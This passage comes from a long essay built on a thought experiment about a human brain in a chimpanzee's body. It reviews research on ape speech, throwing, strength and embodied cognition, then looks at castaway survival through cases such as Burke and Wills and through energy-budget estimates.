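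Both expect that a human brain could produce speech with a monkey's throat, but they disagree about how clear it would be. The agreement matters more to the engineer than the dispute, because even if Lieberman is right, she could still ask for help, though she might have to repeat herself often, especially to strangers or in a noisy place.

A chimpanzee's throat, however, differs from a macaque's in more than size. All great apes have air sacs attached to the larynx, and simulations by Bart de Boer, one of Fitch's co-authors, suggest that these sacs make speech sounds easier to confuse. But *Sketches of chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) hoo’s* suggests that chimpanzees may get close to some human vowels by pushing out and rounding their lips, without positioning their tongues as humans do.

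*Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech* (Ekström, Gannon and colleagues, 2024) analyses old footage of two chimpanzees apparently saying "mama", with four utterances from each. Johnny lived at a sanctuary in Florida, and Renata appeared in a 1962 newsreel from Italy. Renata closed her lips completely for each "m", as a person does, while Johnny's "mama" sometimes sounded closer to "wama". Both used the voice, jaw and lips together to form syllables, although wild chimpanzees make no such sound.

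The researchers then played 61 people one recording of each chimpanzee, mixed in with recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, and told them that all the speakers were humans with speech disorders. About three quarters of the usable answers gave an "m" for the consonants. This figure makes Renata's speech seem clearer than it was, because 41% of the answers for her were unusable, mostly because listeners had taken background noise for extra syllables. The recordings also come from only two animals, and nobody knows how either learned the word. But they do show that a chimpanzee's mouth can produce at least one consonant and a vowel in a recognisable order. Ekström and colleagues think apes have more control over their voices than Fitch's team allowed, but this disagreement is about the chimpanzee's own brain, so it does not affect the engineer.

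If her speech were too unclear, she could sign. Her thumb might blur some handshapes, but people who knew her would learn to read them. She could also point to abstract symbols that stand for words. Researchers gave Kanzi boards of these symbols partly to get around the limits of an ape's voice, as Cowley and Spurrett (2003) explain in *Putting apes (body and language) together again*. In the forest, nobody would understand her speech, signs or symbols, so her chimpanzee's throat would be no great handicap there. It might even help, because she could make the calls that the local chimpanzees recognise.

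### Walking, throwing and strength

Vinding's remaining item is upright walking. Chimpanzees can walk on two legs, but with bent hips and knees, so their muscles must work hard to hold them up. Sockol, Raichlen and Pontzer (2007), in *Chimpanzee locomotor energetics and the origin of human bipedalism*, measured the energy that chimpanzees and people used on a treadmill. People used about 75% less energy to walk than chimpanzees did, whether the chimpanzees walked on two legs or four. For each kilogram of body weight, the engineer would therefore use as much energy to walk three kilometres as she once used to walk twelve. She already needs extra food for her brain, so a long search for food could easily use more energy than it brought in.

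The chimpanzees used about as much energy walking upright as walking on all fours. Although walking would take her a lot of energy either way, she could carry fruit or a stick in her hands without using much more.

Throwing is a much greater loss. *Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing in Homo* (Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues, 2013) explains how people throw so fast. As the thrower draws the arm back, tendons and ligaments around the shoulder stretch, then release their energy and whip the arm forward. This depends on a flexible waist, a shoulder that faces sideways and an upper-arm bone with relatively little twist, a combination chimpanzees lack. Roach puts an adult male chimpanzee's throw at about 20 miles an hour, a third of the speed of a good twelve-year-old baseball pitcher.

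The difference in range is larger still, because the distance a stone travels rises with the square of its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the thrower's height, a stone thrown at 20 miles an hour can travel at most eight metres, and one thrown at 60 more than 70 metres. The slower stone also carries only a ninth of the energy. The engineer could use everything she knew about how objects fly to aim the stone and still do little harm.

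In return, she would be stronger for her weight, though not several times as strong as a man, as stories claim. *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution* (O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed earlier tests and found that chimpanzees outperform humans by about 1.5 times on average, relative to body weight. The team's muscle model gave a ratio of 1.35 for muscles of the same size. The advantage comes partly from fast-twitch fibres, which produce more power but tire sooner. These fibres make up about 67% of a chimpanzee's muscle, a much larger share than in ours.

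These ratios may leave the engineer no stronger than she was. If she weighed 60 kg and now weighs 40, being 1.5 times as strong per kilogram only makes up for the weight she lost. Her body is much better suited to climbing, though, because she has less weight to lift, long arms, hands that hook over branches and feet that grip. She has also gained a coat of hair, thick skin on her knuckles and soles, and large canine teeth.

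### A day in the forest

**Food.** The body helps her most with food. She can reach fruit high in a tree, bite through tough skins and eat leaves that would give a person little nourishment. She can also fish for termites with sticks and crack nuts with stones, as chimpanzees do, and her understanding of tools might let her improve on both techniques. But the body slows her travel between sources of food. A human forager can walk a long way for a good meal, but the engineer would do better to remember where several trees stand close together and when each bears fruit. This could save her much of the energy she wastes in walking, provided that she can learn what is edible.

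**A cutting edge.** For most jobs she can use her teeth. When she needs a blade, perhaps to sharpen a stick, she can smash a stone as Kanzi did and choose the best piece. She could also work around her grip by wedging the core between two rocks. An orangutan called Abang learned to make flakes from a core that the researcher had fixed to a platform, according to *Experimental investigation of orangutans’ lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours*. Her body would slow the engineer down but not stop her. Finer work, such as shaping a small point or tying it to a shaft, would be much harder, and she might never do it as well as a practised human.

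No experiment settles whether she could make fire. To light a fire by friction, a person spins a stick against a piece of wood, pressing down hard, until the hot dust begins to glow. Her palms and long fingers could probably turn the stick, and a small bow would help, since she could hold it in a hooked grip. But she would have to make a cord for the bow and then work steadily with muscles that tire quickly. Her body would probably make lighting a fire slower and less reliable, but not impossible. Her coat of hair means she would need the warmth less than a naked person does, although it would also catch sparks.

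Vinding observes that people gained their advantage over lions mostly by not having to go near them. In a chimpanzee's body, the engineer would lose much of that advantage against a leopard, because she could not throw effectively from a safe distance. She could escape many dangers on the ground by climbing, but leopards climb too. She could make a thrusting spear, which needs a strong grip but no precision. Inside Science notes that chimpanzees already make spear-like weapons from branches for hunting. To use one, however, she would have to let the leopard come within a few metres. Her mind would be most useful before the encounter, when she could choose where to sleep and block the way up with thorny branches.

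None of the four tasks is clearly impossible for her. The body helps with food, hinders toolmaking and fire, and makes her defence depend on planning and company instead of keeping threats at a distance. But a day in the forest is an easy test, because chimpanzees' bodies evolved for life there. Her new body would hinder her more on an open plain, where she would have to walk far and could not climb, or in a workshop where every tool fits a human hand.

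### Does anatomy explain the gap between the species?

Some people go further than Vinding and argue that chimpanzees' minds are not very far behind ours. They think that a body poorly suited to tools did much to hold chimpanzees back, and that many moderate differences between the species added up to an enormous one.

The fossil record partly supports this view. Karakostis and colleagues found that the efficient thumb appeared about two million years ago, and Roach's team dates the full set of throwing features to about the same time. Butchery of large animals also became more systematic around then. *Homo naledi*, a small-brained relative of ours who lived about 300,000 years ago, had an efficient thumb, so good hands did not require a large brain. But archaeologists have found no tools with *H. naledi*, so we cannot tell from this species what such hands achieved without a large brain.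 Brains were also growing in other members of our genus when the efficient thumb and throwing features appeared, which makes it hard to credit the hands with what followed.

Chimpanzees do much less than their hands and mouths allow, which suggests that anatomy is not their main obstacle today. They could pick up the sharp fragments they make by accident, or break stones on purpose by throwing them. Based on Ekström's recordings, they may also be able to form more syllables than they do. The engineer, in the same body, would see the use of a flake at once. This is good evidence that the mind accounts for much of the present difference between a person and a chimpanzee, at least in making things.

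People with disabilities also show that a human mind can find ways around the body's limits. Someone born without hands can learn to write with a foot or the mouth, and deaf people who never speak have full languages in sign. But they live among other people who make tools for them and teach them, so their success does not prove that a whole species with poor hands could have invented writing.

Anatomy may have mattered more to the development of toolmaking over a million years than it would to the engineer's work in a day. A handicap that doubles the time needed to make a tool would hardly stop the engineer, who already knows that the tool is useful. It could stop an animal that has to discover this for itself, because the first crude version might not be useful enough to justify the effort. A bad stone flake is of very little use to a chimpanzee with good teeth, but an early human relative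 with smaller teeth and a better thumb could use one to open a carcass.

The human body may therefore have encouraged toolmaking through its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Lacking fur gives people a reason to make clothes, and climbing badly gives them a reason to build shelters on the ground. The engineer knows how to make both, but she would need them less in a chimpanzee's body.

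## Would the mind stay the same in another body?

A chimpanzee's body might change what the engineer thinks and wants, as well as what she can do. The thought experiment rules this out by assuming that her mind moves with her brain unchanged. Researchers in embodied cognition doubt that this is possible. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, writes that they stress that the body matters to both how and what an organism thinks. If it matters enough, the human mind in E(H, C, s) is not the same as in E(H, H, s), so comparing the two does not show what a human body adds when the mind stays the same.

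Some versions of the view are too weak to conflict with the stipulation. Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, sets aside the observation that someone who knows how to row knows how to row with human arms and legs. Almost everyone would agree that the engineer will need to learn to row again in a chimpanzee's body. The claim becomes interesting only if her perception, reasoning or feelings would change in unexpected ways.

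### Shapiro's case against separable minds

In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) argues against what he calls the separability thesis, which implies that a humanlike mind could exist in a very unhuman body. If the thesis is true, we could infer nothing about a creature's body even from complete knowledge of its mind. *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies* (2007) describes two forms of the thesis. Body neutrality is the idea that a mind is like a computer program, which we can describe without mentioning the machine it runs on. Envatment is the idea that the brain does all the thinking and the body only passes signals to and from the brain, like an antenna.

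Shapiro's alternative is that minds "profoundly reflect" the bodies they are in. In a review of Shapiro's book *The Mind Incarnate*, Sirgiovanni explains that Shapiro treats both theses as empirical and asks which makes the evidence more likely.

His main evidence comes from the senses. When people move their heads, near objects seem to shift more than distant ones, and the brain uses the difference to judge distance. Shapiro counts the movement as a part of seeing, just as much as the brain's comparison of the images from the two eyes. That comparison also depends on the body, because it works only for eyes in a particular arrangement. Suppose one branch is at distance d and another is a little way behind it, at distance d + Δ. If the eyes are a distance I apart, the two views differ by an angle δ of roughly

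δ ≈ I × Δ / d²

so the brain can recover the gap between the branches as Δ ≈ δ × d² / I. Now suppose the engineer's new eyes are a tenth closer together than her old ones. The angle shrinks by a tenth, and if her brain goes on using the old value of I, a gap of 50 cm will look like 45.

This supports Shapiro's point that the body is built into the way people see. Children keep their sense of depth as their heads grow and their eyes move apart, which suggests that the brain can revise the calculation. The engineer would probably misjudge the distance to some branches at first and then improve.

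In *Book Smart*, Shapiro told Wolff (2004) that beings with other kinds of bodies "would not have anything like human perceptual experiences". That may be true of the snakelike creatures he discusses in the book. Like a human, a chimpanzee has two forward-facing eyes, an ear on each side and a head that turns, so by the same reasoning the engineer's perceptual experiences should change much less.

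He applies a similar argument to concepts, drawing on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They argue that stationary spheres floating in a fluid would have no concept of front or back, and that people build abstract ideas on such bodily concepts, such as thinking of happiness as up and sadness as down. But chimpanzees also have fronts and backs, and they experience up and down too. The adult engineer would already have her concepts. Only the newborn would have to form them from a chimpanzee's experience, which would provide most of the same basis for them.

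Sirgiovanni objects more generally that the separability thesis concerns how we can describe or investigate minds. Someone can describe a mind without mentioning its body and still believe that it could not exist without one, so Shapiro could refute the thesis without showing that a mind and its body are inseparable. Shapiro also argues that few kinds of brain could produce a humanlike mind, and *The mind incarnate* (2006), another review, rates this as by far his more significant contribution. This argument does not affect the engineer, because she has kept her human brain.

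### What would a vat have to do?

Envatment is named after a philosophers' thought experiment in which scientists remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients and connect its nerves to a computer that sends the signals a body would normally send. Readers are meant to agree that the brain's experience would continue as before. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) imagine this case and work out what the equipment would have to do.

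A vat that kept a brain alive would have to supply blood, or something like it, in the right places at the right moments. Active brain cells release substances that increase the blood flow near them, so a pump with a fixed setting would not be enough. The vat would also have to manage sugar, which a living brain can raise by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline. The cortisol then acts back on the brain. Salts and water would need similar feedback loops. Because the brain's needs depend on what it is doing, the brain must be able to control the vat.

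The computer's task would be no easier, since imitating sight alone would mean stimulating every fibre of the optic nerve and changing the pattern to match each eye movement the brain tried to make. Cosmelli and Thompson think the practical solution would be to give the brain real sense organs and muscles. They conclude that a vat that could do all this would be a substitute body, and the brain in it would be an agent in the world.

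Cosmelli and Thompson go further and propose that a whole living system, of which the brain is only a part, produces consciousness. They rely partly on the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who both trace the basic sense of self to the brain's constant monitoring and regulation of the body. The usual reply, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that a body may cause experience without being part of what experience consists of. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that nobody has a clear way to draw this distinction in biology, and that if crucial brain processes cannot happen without a body, we have reason to count the body as more than a support. This seems too quick, because those processes cannot happen without oxygen either, and few people would call oxygen part of the mind.

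*Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2012) continues the dispute about consciousness, but the engineer's case does not depend on resolving it. Her brain is connected to a heart, glands, muscles and eyes, so she already has the substitute body that the argument requires. Cosmelli and Thompson give a reason to doubt that a brain could think normally in a jar, but they do not show that it needs the body it grew up with.

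Cosmelli and Thompson cite an experiment on ferrets to show how much the brain's activity depends on parts of the body outside the nervous system. As young ferrets grow, the cells in their auditory cortex become better at distinguishing where sounds come from. Thomas Mrsic-Flogel and his colleagues played infant ferrets sounds altered to arrive as if through an adult's ears. The change in how the brain coded space seemed to come entirely from the ears. But the experiment also shows that an infant's brain can make good use of an adult's ears straight away, which suggests that a human brain might be able to use a chimpanzee's.

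### Could another body play the same part?

Clark thinks researchers who stress the body often mean one of two things. Some think the particular human body contributes directly to the human mind, so a creature with another sort of body could not have quite the same thoughts or experiences. Others think the body matters because of the job it does in a larger process that includes the brain and the surroundings. On this view, which Clark calls extended functionalism, anything that does the same job could take the body's place.

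An experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues shows what such a job might be. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, moving one block at a time with a mouse while the researchers tracked their eyes. The participants looked back at the pattern far more often than one might expect, often both before and after picking up a block. They usually did not notice when a computer program changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere. They seemed to store only a colour or a position at each glance and then look again for the other, instead of remembering both.

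Clark then imagines an accountant called Ada, who works quickly through long columns of figures by jotting down intermediate results and glancing back at them. A snakelike creature called Adder does the same calculation by wriggling on a touch-sensitive floor and feeling the symbols the floor displays. A third being, Odder, does in its head some of the steps that the others do on paper or on the floor. As far as accountancy goes, Clark sees no reason why their thinking should differ. He accuses Shapiro of concluding that the same thinking requires the same body just because bodies take part in thinking.

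This is persuasive for calculation. The engineer could work out whether a branch will bear her weight by scratching figures in the mud, even if her thumb was too short to hold a pencil properly. Perception is a harder case. Clark imagines a creature with one eye that darts from side to side to gather the information that two eyes would give. He thinks it could calculate depth by the same method as a person, "perhaps with some canny tweaks" to its brain. The surgeon did not tweak the engineer's brain. Clark's example shows that a humanlike mind could exist in a different body, but whether the engineer's brain would produce one in a chimpanzee's body depends on how well it can learn. The experiments with extra thumbs and virtual limbs make it likely that her brain could learn to control the new body's movements, although nobody has tested this for a whole body.

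Clark makes an exception for the sense of space. He doubts that we can really imagine people who see the world upside down, yet climb, reach and plan their movements perfectly and are never surprised when they succeed. His reason is that seeing something as above us seems to involve being ready to reach up for it. A paralysed person can have the same experience, because it depends on this readiness rather than on actual movement. If he is right, the world might look subtly wrong to the engineer until she learned to act in it, and then look normal again.

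Mog Stapleton thinks this emphasis on limbs and senses leaves out too much, and argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that at least some details of our physiology matter fundamentally to thought and consciousness. If so, the chimpanzee's glands and gut would be more likely than its hands to alter the engineer's mind.

### Otto's notebook

If the body matters only for its role, there is no obvious reason to exclude things outside the body that play the same role. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the surroundings can play an active part in thinking, and that a mind may include things outside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. He writes useful information in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. According to Brie Gertler, the contentious step in the argument is the claim that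 some of Otto's beliefs are literally in the notebook.

One difficulty is that a notebook, unlike memory, does not update itself or connect one entry with another. Clark replies that a rough likeness is enough, provided that the information is available to guide what Otto does. A review of *Supersizing the Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* asks how rough the likeness can become before we should stop calling the entries beliefs.

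The engineer presumably relied on a phone, drawings and tables of materials. On Clark and Chalmers's view, some of these may have been parts of her mind that the surgeon left behind. She would also have lost those parts if she had gone into the forest in her own body without them. This view complicates the definition of cognitive ability as what a mind can do apart from its means of acting, because it makes some of those means part of the mind. The definition is still useful because we can compare how well she reasons with and without these aids, whether or not we count them as part of her mind.

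### Thinking without arms or movement

According to one influential theory, people understand an action by covertly simulating it with the brain areas they would use to perform it. If so, people who have never had arms should struggle to understand what others do with theirs. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this prediction in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). In a series of experiments, participants born with no upper limbs or very short ones judged, predicted and remembered arm and hand movements that they had never been able to make.

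Despite some variation between individuals, people without arms did as well as people with ordinary arms. Both groups also saw a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, except when this would have put it in an awkward posture. Researchers had taken this error as a sign that the observer was simulating the movement, but the people without arms had presumably learned how arms move by watching them.

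The sample was small because such people are rare, and they had spent their lives among people with arms. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that a person needs to have a limb to think about what it does. The engineer should still understand what human hands can do, and she could learn a lot about climbing by watching chimpanzees before she can climb well herself.

People can still reason well after losing almost all movement. Stephen Hawking did most of his work in physics while motor neurone disease was taking away nearly all his movement. He was exceptional, but many people with locked-in syndrome can also reason and remember well. They are awake but can move little except their eyes, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. They do have trouble with some tasks, such as imagining movements of the body, as Massimiliano Conson and colleagues reported in *Selective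 motor imagery defect in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2008).

These people learned to think before they became paralysed, so their case is closer to the adult transplant than to the newborn one. They also kept their own hearts, guts and glands. Their ability to reason shows that an adult can think without moving. Cosmelli and Thompson could accept this, because a paralysed body still feeds and regulates its brain.

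Other researchers have failed to reproduce several of the best-known findings that the body shapes thought. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier with a pen between their teeth, which forces a sort of smile, than with it between their lips. A joint attempt by many laboratories to repeat the experiment, published in 2016, found almost no difference. Another famous result was that people respond faster to a sentence such as "Art gave you the pen" if they answer by moving a hand towards themselves. Richard Morey and colleagues (2022), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, found no reliable effect in any of the participating laboratories.

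Some of this research has held up. In 2022 the Many Smiles Collaboration, a large international project, found that people felt slightly happier when they deliberately posed a smile or copied one from a photograph, though its results for holding a pen in the mouth were inconclusive. The failures weaken the claim that small movements constantly influence our judgements and our understanding of words. They have little bearing on Shapiro's argument about depth perception or on the loops that keep a brain supplied with sugar.

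### Hormones, hunger and the senses

A chimpanzee's body would probably affect the engineer's feelings more than her arithmetic. Nobody has observed a human brain under the influence of another species' glands, so any description of the change is conjecture.

Hunger is the safest guess for what would change the engineer's thinking, because there is some human evidence. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45, healthy men who ate about half their usual amount for several months became preoccupied with food and lost interest in much else. The engineer's brain needs more energy than her chimpanzee body evolved to supply. If she cannot make up the difference, she may find it hard to think about anything but food when she most needs to plan.

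Her tastes might also change, since she now has a chimpanzee's tongue, nose and stomach. Leaves that were once too bitter to swallow might become tolerable and not make her ill. That would help her, but she might still avoid them for weeks because she remembers disliking such food in her human body.

The effects of hormones are harder to predict. Cortisol, testosterone and oestrogen are the same molecules in both species, so her brain would respond to them, but the amounts and timing might differ. If her new adrenal glands responded more strongly to the same signal than her old ones did, a rustle in the leaves that once made her curious might make her panic. If they responded more weakly, she might be too calm around leopards. There is no good evidence that either would happen, and her brain might adjust if it did.

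The newborn's mind would probably change more than the engineer's. Cosmelli and Thompson point out that sex hormones, and leptin from body fat, influence how nerve cells connect as the nervous system develops. Twitches during sleep also help to fit the spinal reflexes to the body's anatomy. A brain that grew up with a chimpanzee's hormones and twitches might suit its body better than the engineer's brain would, and be less like an ordinary human brain. Nobody knows how different it would be, since most of it would already have formed in a human body before birth.

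### Reasoning, skills, emotions and desires

The engineer's abstract reasoning is the part of her mind most likely to stay the same in a chimpanzee's body. Paralysed people reason well, and a person can do the same calculation on their fingers, on paper or in mud. She would reason worse if she were starving or terrified, but so would anyone in a human body.

She would keep some skills better than others. She would still know that a bowstring must be tight and that a knot can slip, but she would lose some of the feel for tying one, because it depends partly on her human hands. She would keep the general method for seeing depth and locating sounds but would have to adjust the details.

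Emotions probably depend more closely on the body. Damasio thinks bodily reactions help people choose by summing up past experience as a good or bad feeling about an option. If he is right, the engineer's judgement could suffer even with her logic intact, because a chimpanzee's heart and gut might send her brain unfamiliar signals. Clark notes that this theory requires a body but does not seem to require a particular type, so the engineer might learn to read the new signals as she learned to read the old ones.

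Some of her desires should last, because they rest on memory. She would want to see her children whatever body she was in. Others, such as wanting a cooked meal or a warm bed, might fade if the chimpanzee's body made raw fruit and a nest of branches comfortable enough. This could happen without any loss of cognitive ability, and it would make her effectiveness harder to judge, because if she has no roof after a year, she may have failed to build one or may no longer have wanted it enough to try.

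## Can a naked person survive in the wild by intelligence?

In the castaway case, the engineer has her own body back. She can hold a needle, throw a stone hard and walk long distances efficiently, and she has the mind she grew up with. If a human mind in a human body were enough to survive, she should cope in the forest at least as well as the animals around her.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich would bet on monkeys to outlast people in the wild. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he imagines parachuting fifty co-workers and fifty Costa Rican capuchin monkeys into a tropical forest in central Africa. The people may wear clothes, but neither team has knives, matches, pots, rope or medicine. The team with more survivors after two years wins. *Our collective brain* (2016), published in the Inquirer, shortens the game to one year and takes away the people's clothes. Henrich expects the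 people to lose badly, because few of them could light a fire without matches, make a bow or a water container, or recognise a poisonous plant.

The monkeys would have trouble too. Capuchins rely on social learning (Perry 2011, *Social traditions and social learning in capuchin monkeys (Cebus)*), and these ones would have learned about Costa Rican fruits, not African ones. The simulations in *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials* suggest that young orangutans build up a full diet fast enough only by learning from others. Some primates released into unfamiliar habitats have died from feeding mistakes, according to the same article.

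If the monkeys still won, their bodies would be much of the reason. They have fur, can feed and sleep in the treetops, and don't need much food because they weigh only about three kilograms. Humans and monkeys differ in body as well as mind, so a human defeat would not show that intelligence is of little use in a forest.

### A lone human and a lone chimpanzee

Magnus Vinding's comparison of a lone human with a lone chimpanzee is fairer, because the two are closer in size and neither has companions. In the conversation that Baumann published, Gloor reads Vinding as saying that intelligence lies largely in an environment rich in tools and culture. Gloor himself treats the difference in intelligence between the lone human and the lone chimpanzee as having little practical effect.

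Whether a naked person or a chimpanzee would do better depends on where they are and for how long. A chimpanzee in its home forest would easily beat a newcomer, mainly because it spent years beside its mother learning what to eat there. A better test would put both in an unfamiliar forest. The Frankfurt Zoological Society did something like this with chimpanzees alone in the 1960s, when it released 17 from European zoos on Rubondo, an island in Lake Victoria. They found enough to eat and bred, and their descendants still live there. But they had one another, and they came originally from the wild, so some may have remembered how to forage.

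In an unfamiliar forest, the chimpanzee would probably do better than the engineer for the first month. It can reach more fruit, digest more leaves and spend the night in a tree. After a year, a person with a fire, a store of dried food and a fence of thorns might be doing better than the chimpanzee, but surviving long enough to make these would be difficult.

### Burke and Wills

Henrich's evidence comes from explorers who ran out of supplies in places where other people lived. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) calls this the "lost European explorer experiment". The best-known case is Robert Burke's attempt to cross Australia from south to north.

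In December 1860 Burke left a base camp at Cooper's Creek, in the interior, with William Wills, John King and Charles Gray. According to Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, they took five loaded camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. After eight weeks they reached tidal swamps on the north coast and turned back. Their food ran short, so they ate the pack animals, and Gray died on the way. When the other three reached the camp in April 1861, they found that the men they had left there had ridden off that morning.

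Some buried food remained, and the three tried to reach a cattle station near Mount Hopeless, to the south-west, but they never got away from the creek. *Lost explorers*, a school lesson based on Henrich's book, explains that once their last camel was dead, they could not carry enough water to leave the creek.

The Yandruwandha people lived along the creek and gave the explorers fish and nardoo cakes. Nardoo is a fern with clover-like leaves, and people grind its hard spore cases into flour. The Dig Tree's *bush tucker* describes how Wills stayed in the Yandruwandha camp, learned people's names, ate baked rats with pleasure and gave fish hooks and sugar in return. Burke was less friendly. When a man who had just given him fish took a piece of oilcloth, Burke ran after him and fired over his head, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG).

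Then the Yandruwandha moved on. The explorers gathered and ground nardoo for themselves, and it became most of their diet. It filled them up, but they grew weaker. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant, but for the weakness one feels". He and Burke were dead by early July. King went looking for the Yandruwandha, who took him in and fed him until a relief party arrived in September.

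More than a century later, researchers proposed a cause. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1). A lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which damages the nerves and the heart. The blog *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006) says the explorers' journals describe the usual progression of its symptoms. King had nerve damage in both legs for the rest of his life. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* gives malnutrition as the cause of death and says that beriberi hastened it. This more cautious account seems right, since the men were already worn out when they began to live on nardoo.

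Accounts differ on how the Yandruwandha ate nardoo safely. According to the blog, they mixed the ground spore cases with plenty of water, which the explorers did not do. The National Museum also credits careful preparation, which it thinks removed the enzyme. According to the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, preparation destroyed only part of the enzyme, and a varied diet supplied the vitamins that nardoo lacked. If this last account is correct, copying the recipe perfectly would not have been enough. The explorers would also have needed to know which other plants and animals to eat, and how to get them.

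### Other lost expeditions

Henrich also describes how Isaac Strain, an American naval officer, led 27 men into the forest of the Isthmus of Darien, in Panama, in 1854. They ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke, they failed to make a good replacement, although they were experienced outdoorsmen. They also failed to make the spears and canoes that the Cuna used. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and most survived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides found the rest. Their situation was close to the contest with the capuchins, since monkeys live in that forest without difficulty.

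Henrich's Arctic example is less clear. Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reports that he and 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped them off King William Island. Inuit lived in the region, so Henrich attributes the deaths to a lack of knowledge. But *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists scurvy, botulism and lead poisoning from the solder in food tins among the proposed causes. The island might also have had too little food for more than a hundred extra people, however well they hunted.

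Half a century later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island with a crew of six and learned from the Inuit how to dress, travel and eat. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) recounts that when he reached the South Pole in 1911, he credited his success to what they had taught him. His men ate fresh seal and penguin, as the Inuit ate fresh meat in the Arctic. The Inuit had never hunted penguins, so Amundsen had to see that the practice would work with a different animal on another continent. This is an example of how intelligence can help someone extend a method they have already learned.

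### How long would her fat last?

The engineer's first limit is food, and an energy budget gives a rough idea of how long she has. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose she spends 2,500 kcal a day walking, digging and carrying, and finds 800. Her deficit is then 1,700 kcal a day. If she has 9 kg of fat that her body can use, and each kilogram supplies 7,700 kcal, it lasts

(9 × 7,700) / (2,500 − 800) = 69,300 / 1,700 ≈ 41 days

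Other assumptions give different answers:

| What she does | Spent per day (kcal) | Found per day (kcal) | Days until the fat is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forages badly | 2,500 | 800 | 41 |
| Forages twice as well | 2,500 | 1,600 | 77 |
| Lies still and eats nothing | 1,500 | 0 | 46 |
| Forages badly in severe cold | 3,900 | 800 | 22 |

Foraging badly is worse than resting, because it burns an extra 1,000 kcal a day and brings in only 800. The estimated survival time at rest is realistic, since the ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 lived for 46 to 73 days with beds and water.

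The figure for cold draws on *Living Naked in the Cold* (Hill, 2023), a study of three groups of peoples who lived naked or nearly naked through winters with temperatures around freezing: Aboriginal Australians, the Bushmen of southern Africa, and the Yamana and Alakaluf of Tierra del Fuego. Hill estimates that in winter they used 2.6 times their resting energy, close to the highest daily rates ever measured. If the engineer's resting rate is 1,500 kcal a day, that comes to 3,900 kcal a day. A naked human body can therefore survive such a winter, but only with more food than the engineer has.

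She would learn nothing by lying still, though, so she might accept a loss at first to get better at finding food. Suppose she finds g kcal more each day than the day before. She breaks even after 1,700/g days, and by then has used 1,700²/(2g) kcal of fat. To keep this below 69,300, g must be at least 21. She would have to go from finding 800 kcal a day to 2,500 in about twelve weeks.

Foragers take much longer than that to become expert. *The life history of human foraging* (Jeremy Koster and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. Although hunters stayed good at hunting for much of their adult lives, they were most productive, on average, between the ages of 30 and 35. The engineer is nearly that age but is still a beginner.

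She has only herself to feed, and some kinds of gathering are easier than hunting, so she does not need to be an expert hunter. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, children collect a good part of their own food, but older people show them where to dig. Boyd and his co-authors say that the lost explorers had ample time to learn. A few months might be ample with a teacher, but on these figures it would barely be enough without one.

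### Televised survival

The economist Brad DeLong has used a television series to make a similar calculation. *Naked and Afraid* puts two strangers in the wild for 21 days without clothes, usually with one tool each. The camera crew may step in only for a medical emergency (Offgrid, *Naked and Afraid*). In *Anthology Super-Intelligence*, DeLong (2026) describes what happened in the Ecuadorian Amazon to Melissa Miller, an expert in wilderness skills who had a fishing line, and Chance Davis, a former US Army Ranger who had a knife.

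Miller lost 17 pounds (7.7 kg). DeLong converts this into a deficit of about 2,800 kcal a day and estimates that she would have lost only nine pounds if she had lain down and fasted. By his estimate, she used more energy searching for food than the food provided, as in the engineer's bad foraging.

The exact deficit is uncertain because the calculation treats all the lost weight as fat. If two kilograms were water, the deficit would be about 2,100 kcal. For Davis, who lost 32 pounds, the same method gives a deficit of more than 5,300 kcal a day, which is hard to believe for someone short of food in a jungle. DeLong's explanation is that Davis had little fat to lose and burned muscle, which yields only a third as much energy per pound.

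Miller solved many of the problems that Henrich expects to defeat office workers. She built a platform and dried palm fibres on it for two days until they were dry enough to light, then raised the fire and dug a moat around it to protect it from the rain. She and Davis covered themselves in mud against mosquitoes and spread ash to keep ants out of the shelter. Her skills did not provide enough food or prevent infection. Afterwards she had fungus under her nails, hundreds of thorns in her hands and feet, and four abscesses that surgeons had to remove.

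The programme is in some ways an easier test than being a castaway. Former contestants have described medics giving them fluids through a drip and rangers checking plants before anyone ate them, and some people reportedly took food from the crew. It is also harder in one way, because three weeks is too short for the gradual improvement that might make foraging worthwhile. Contestants also know when the programme will end, so they can reasonably choose to starve for 21 days, a strategy that would be hopeless for a castaway.

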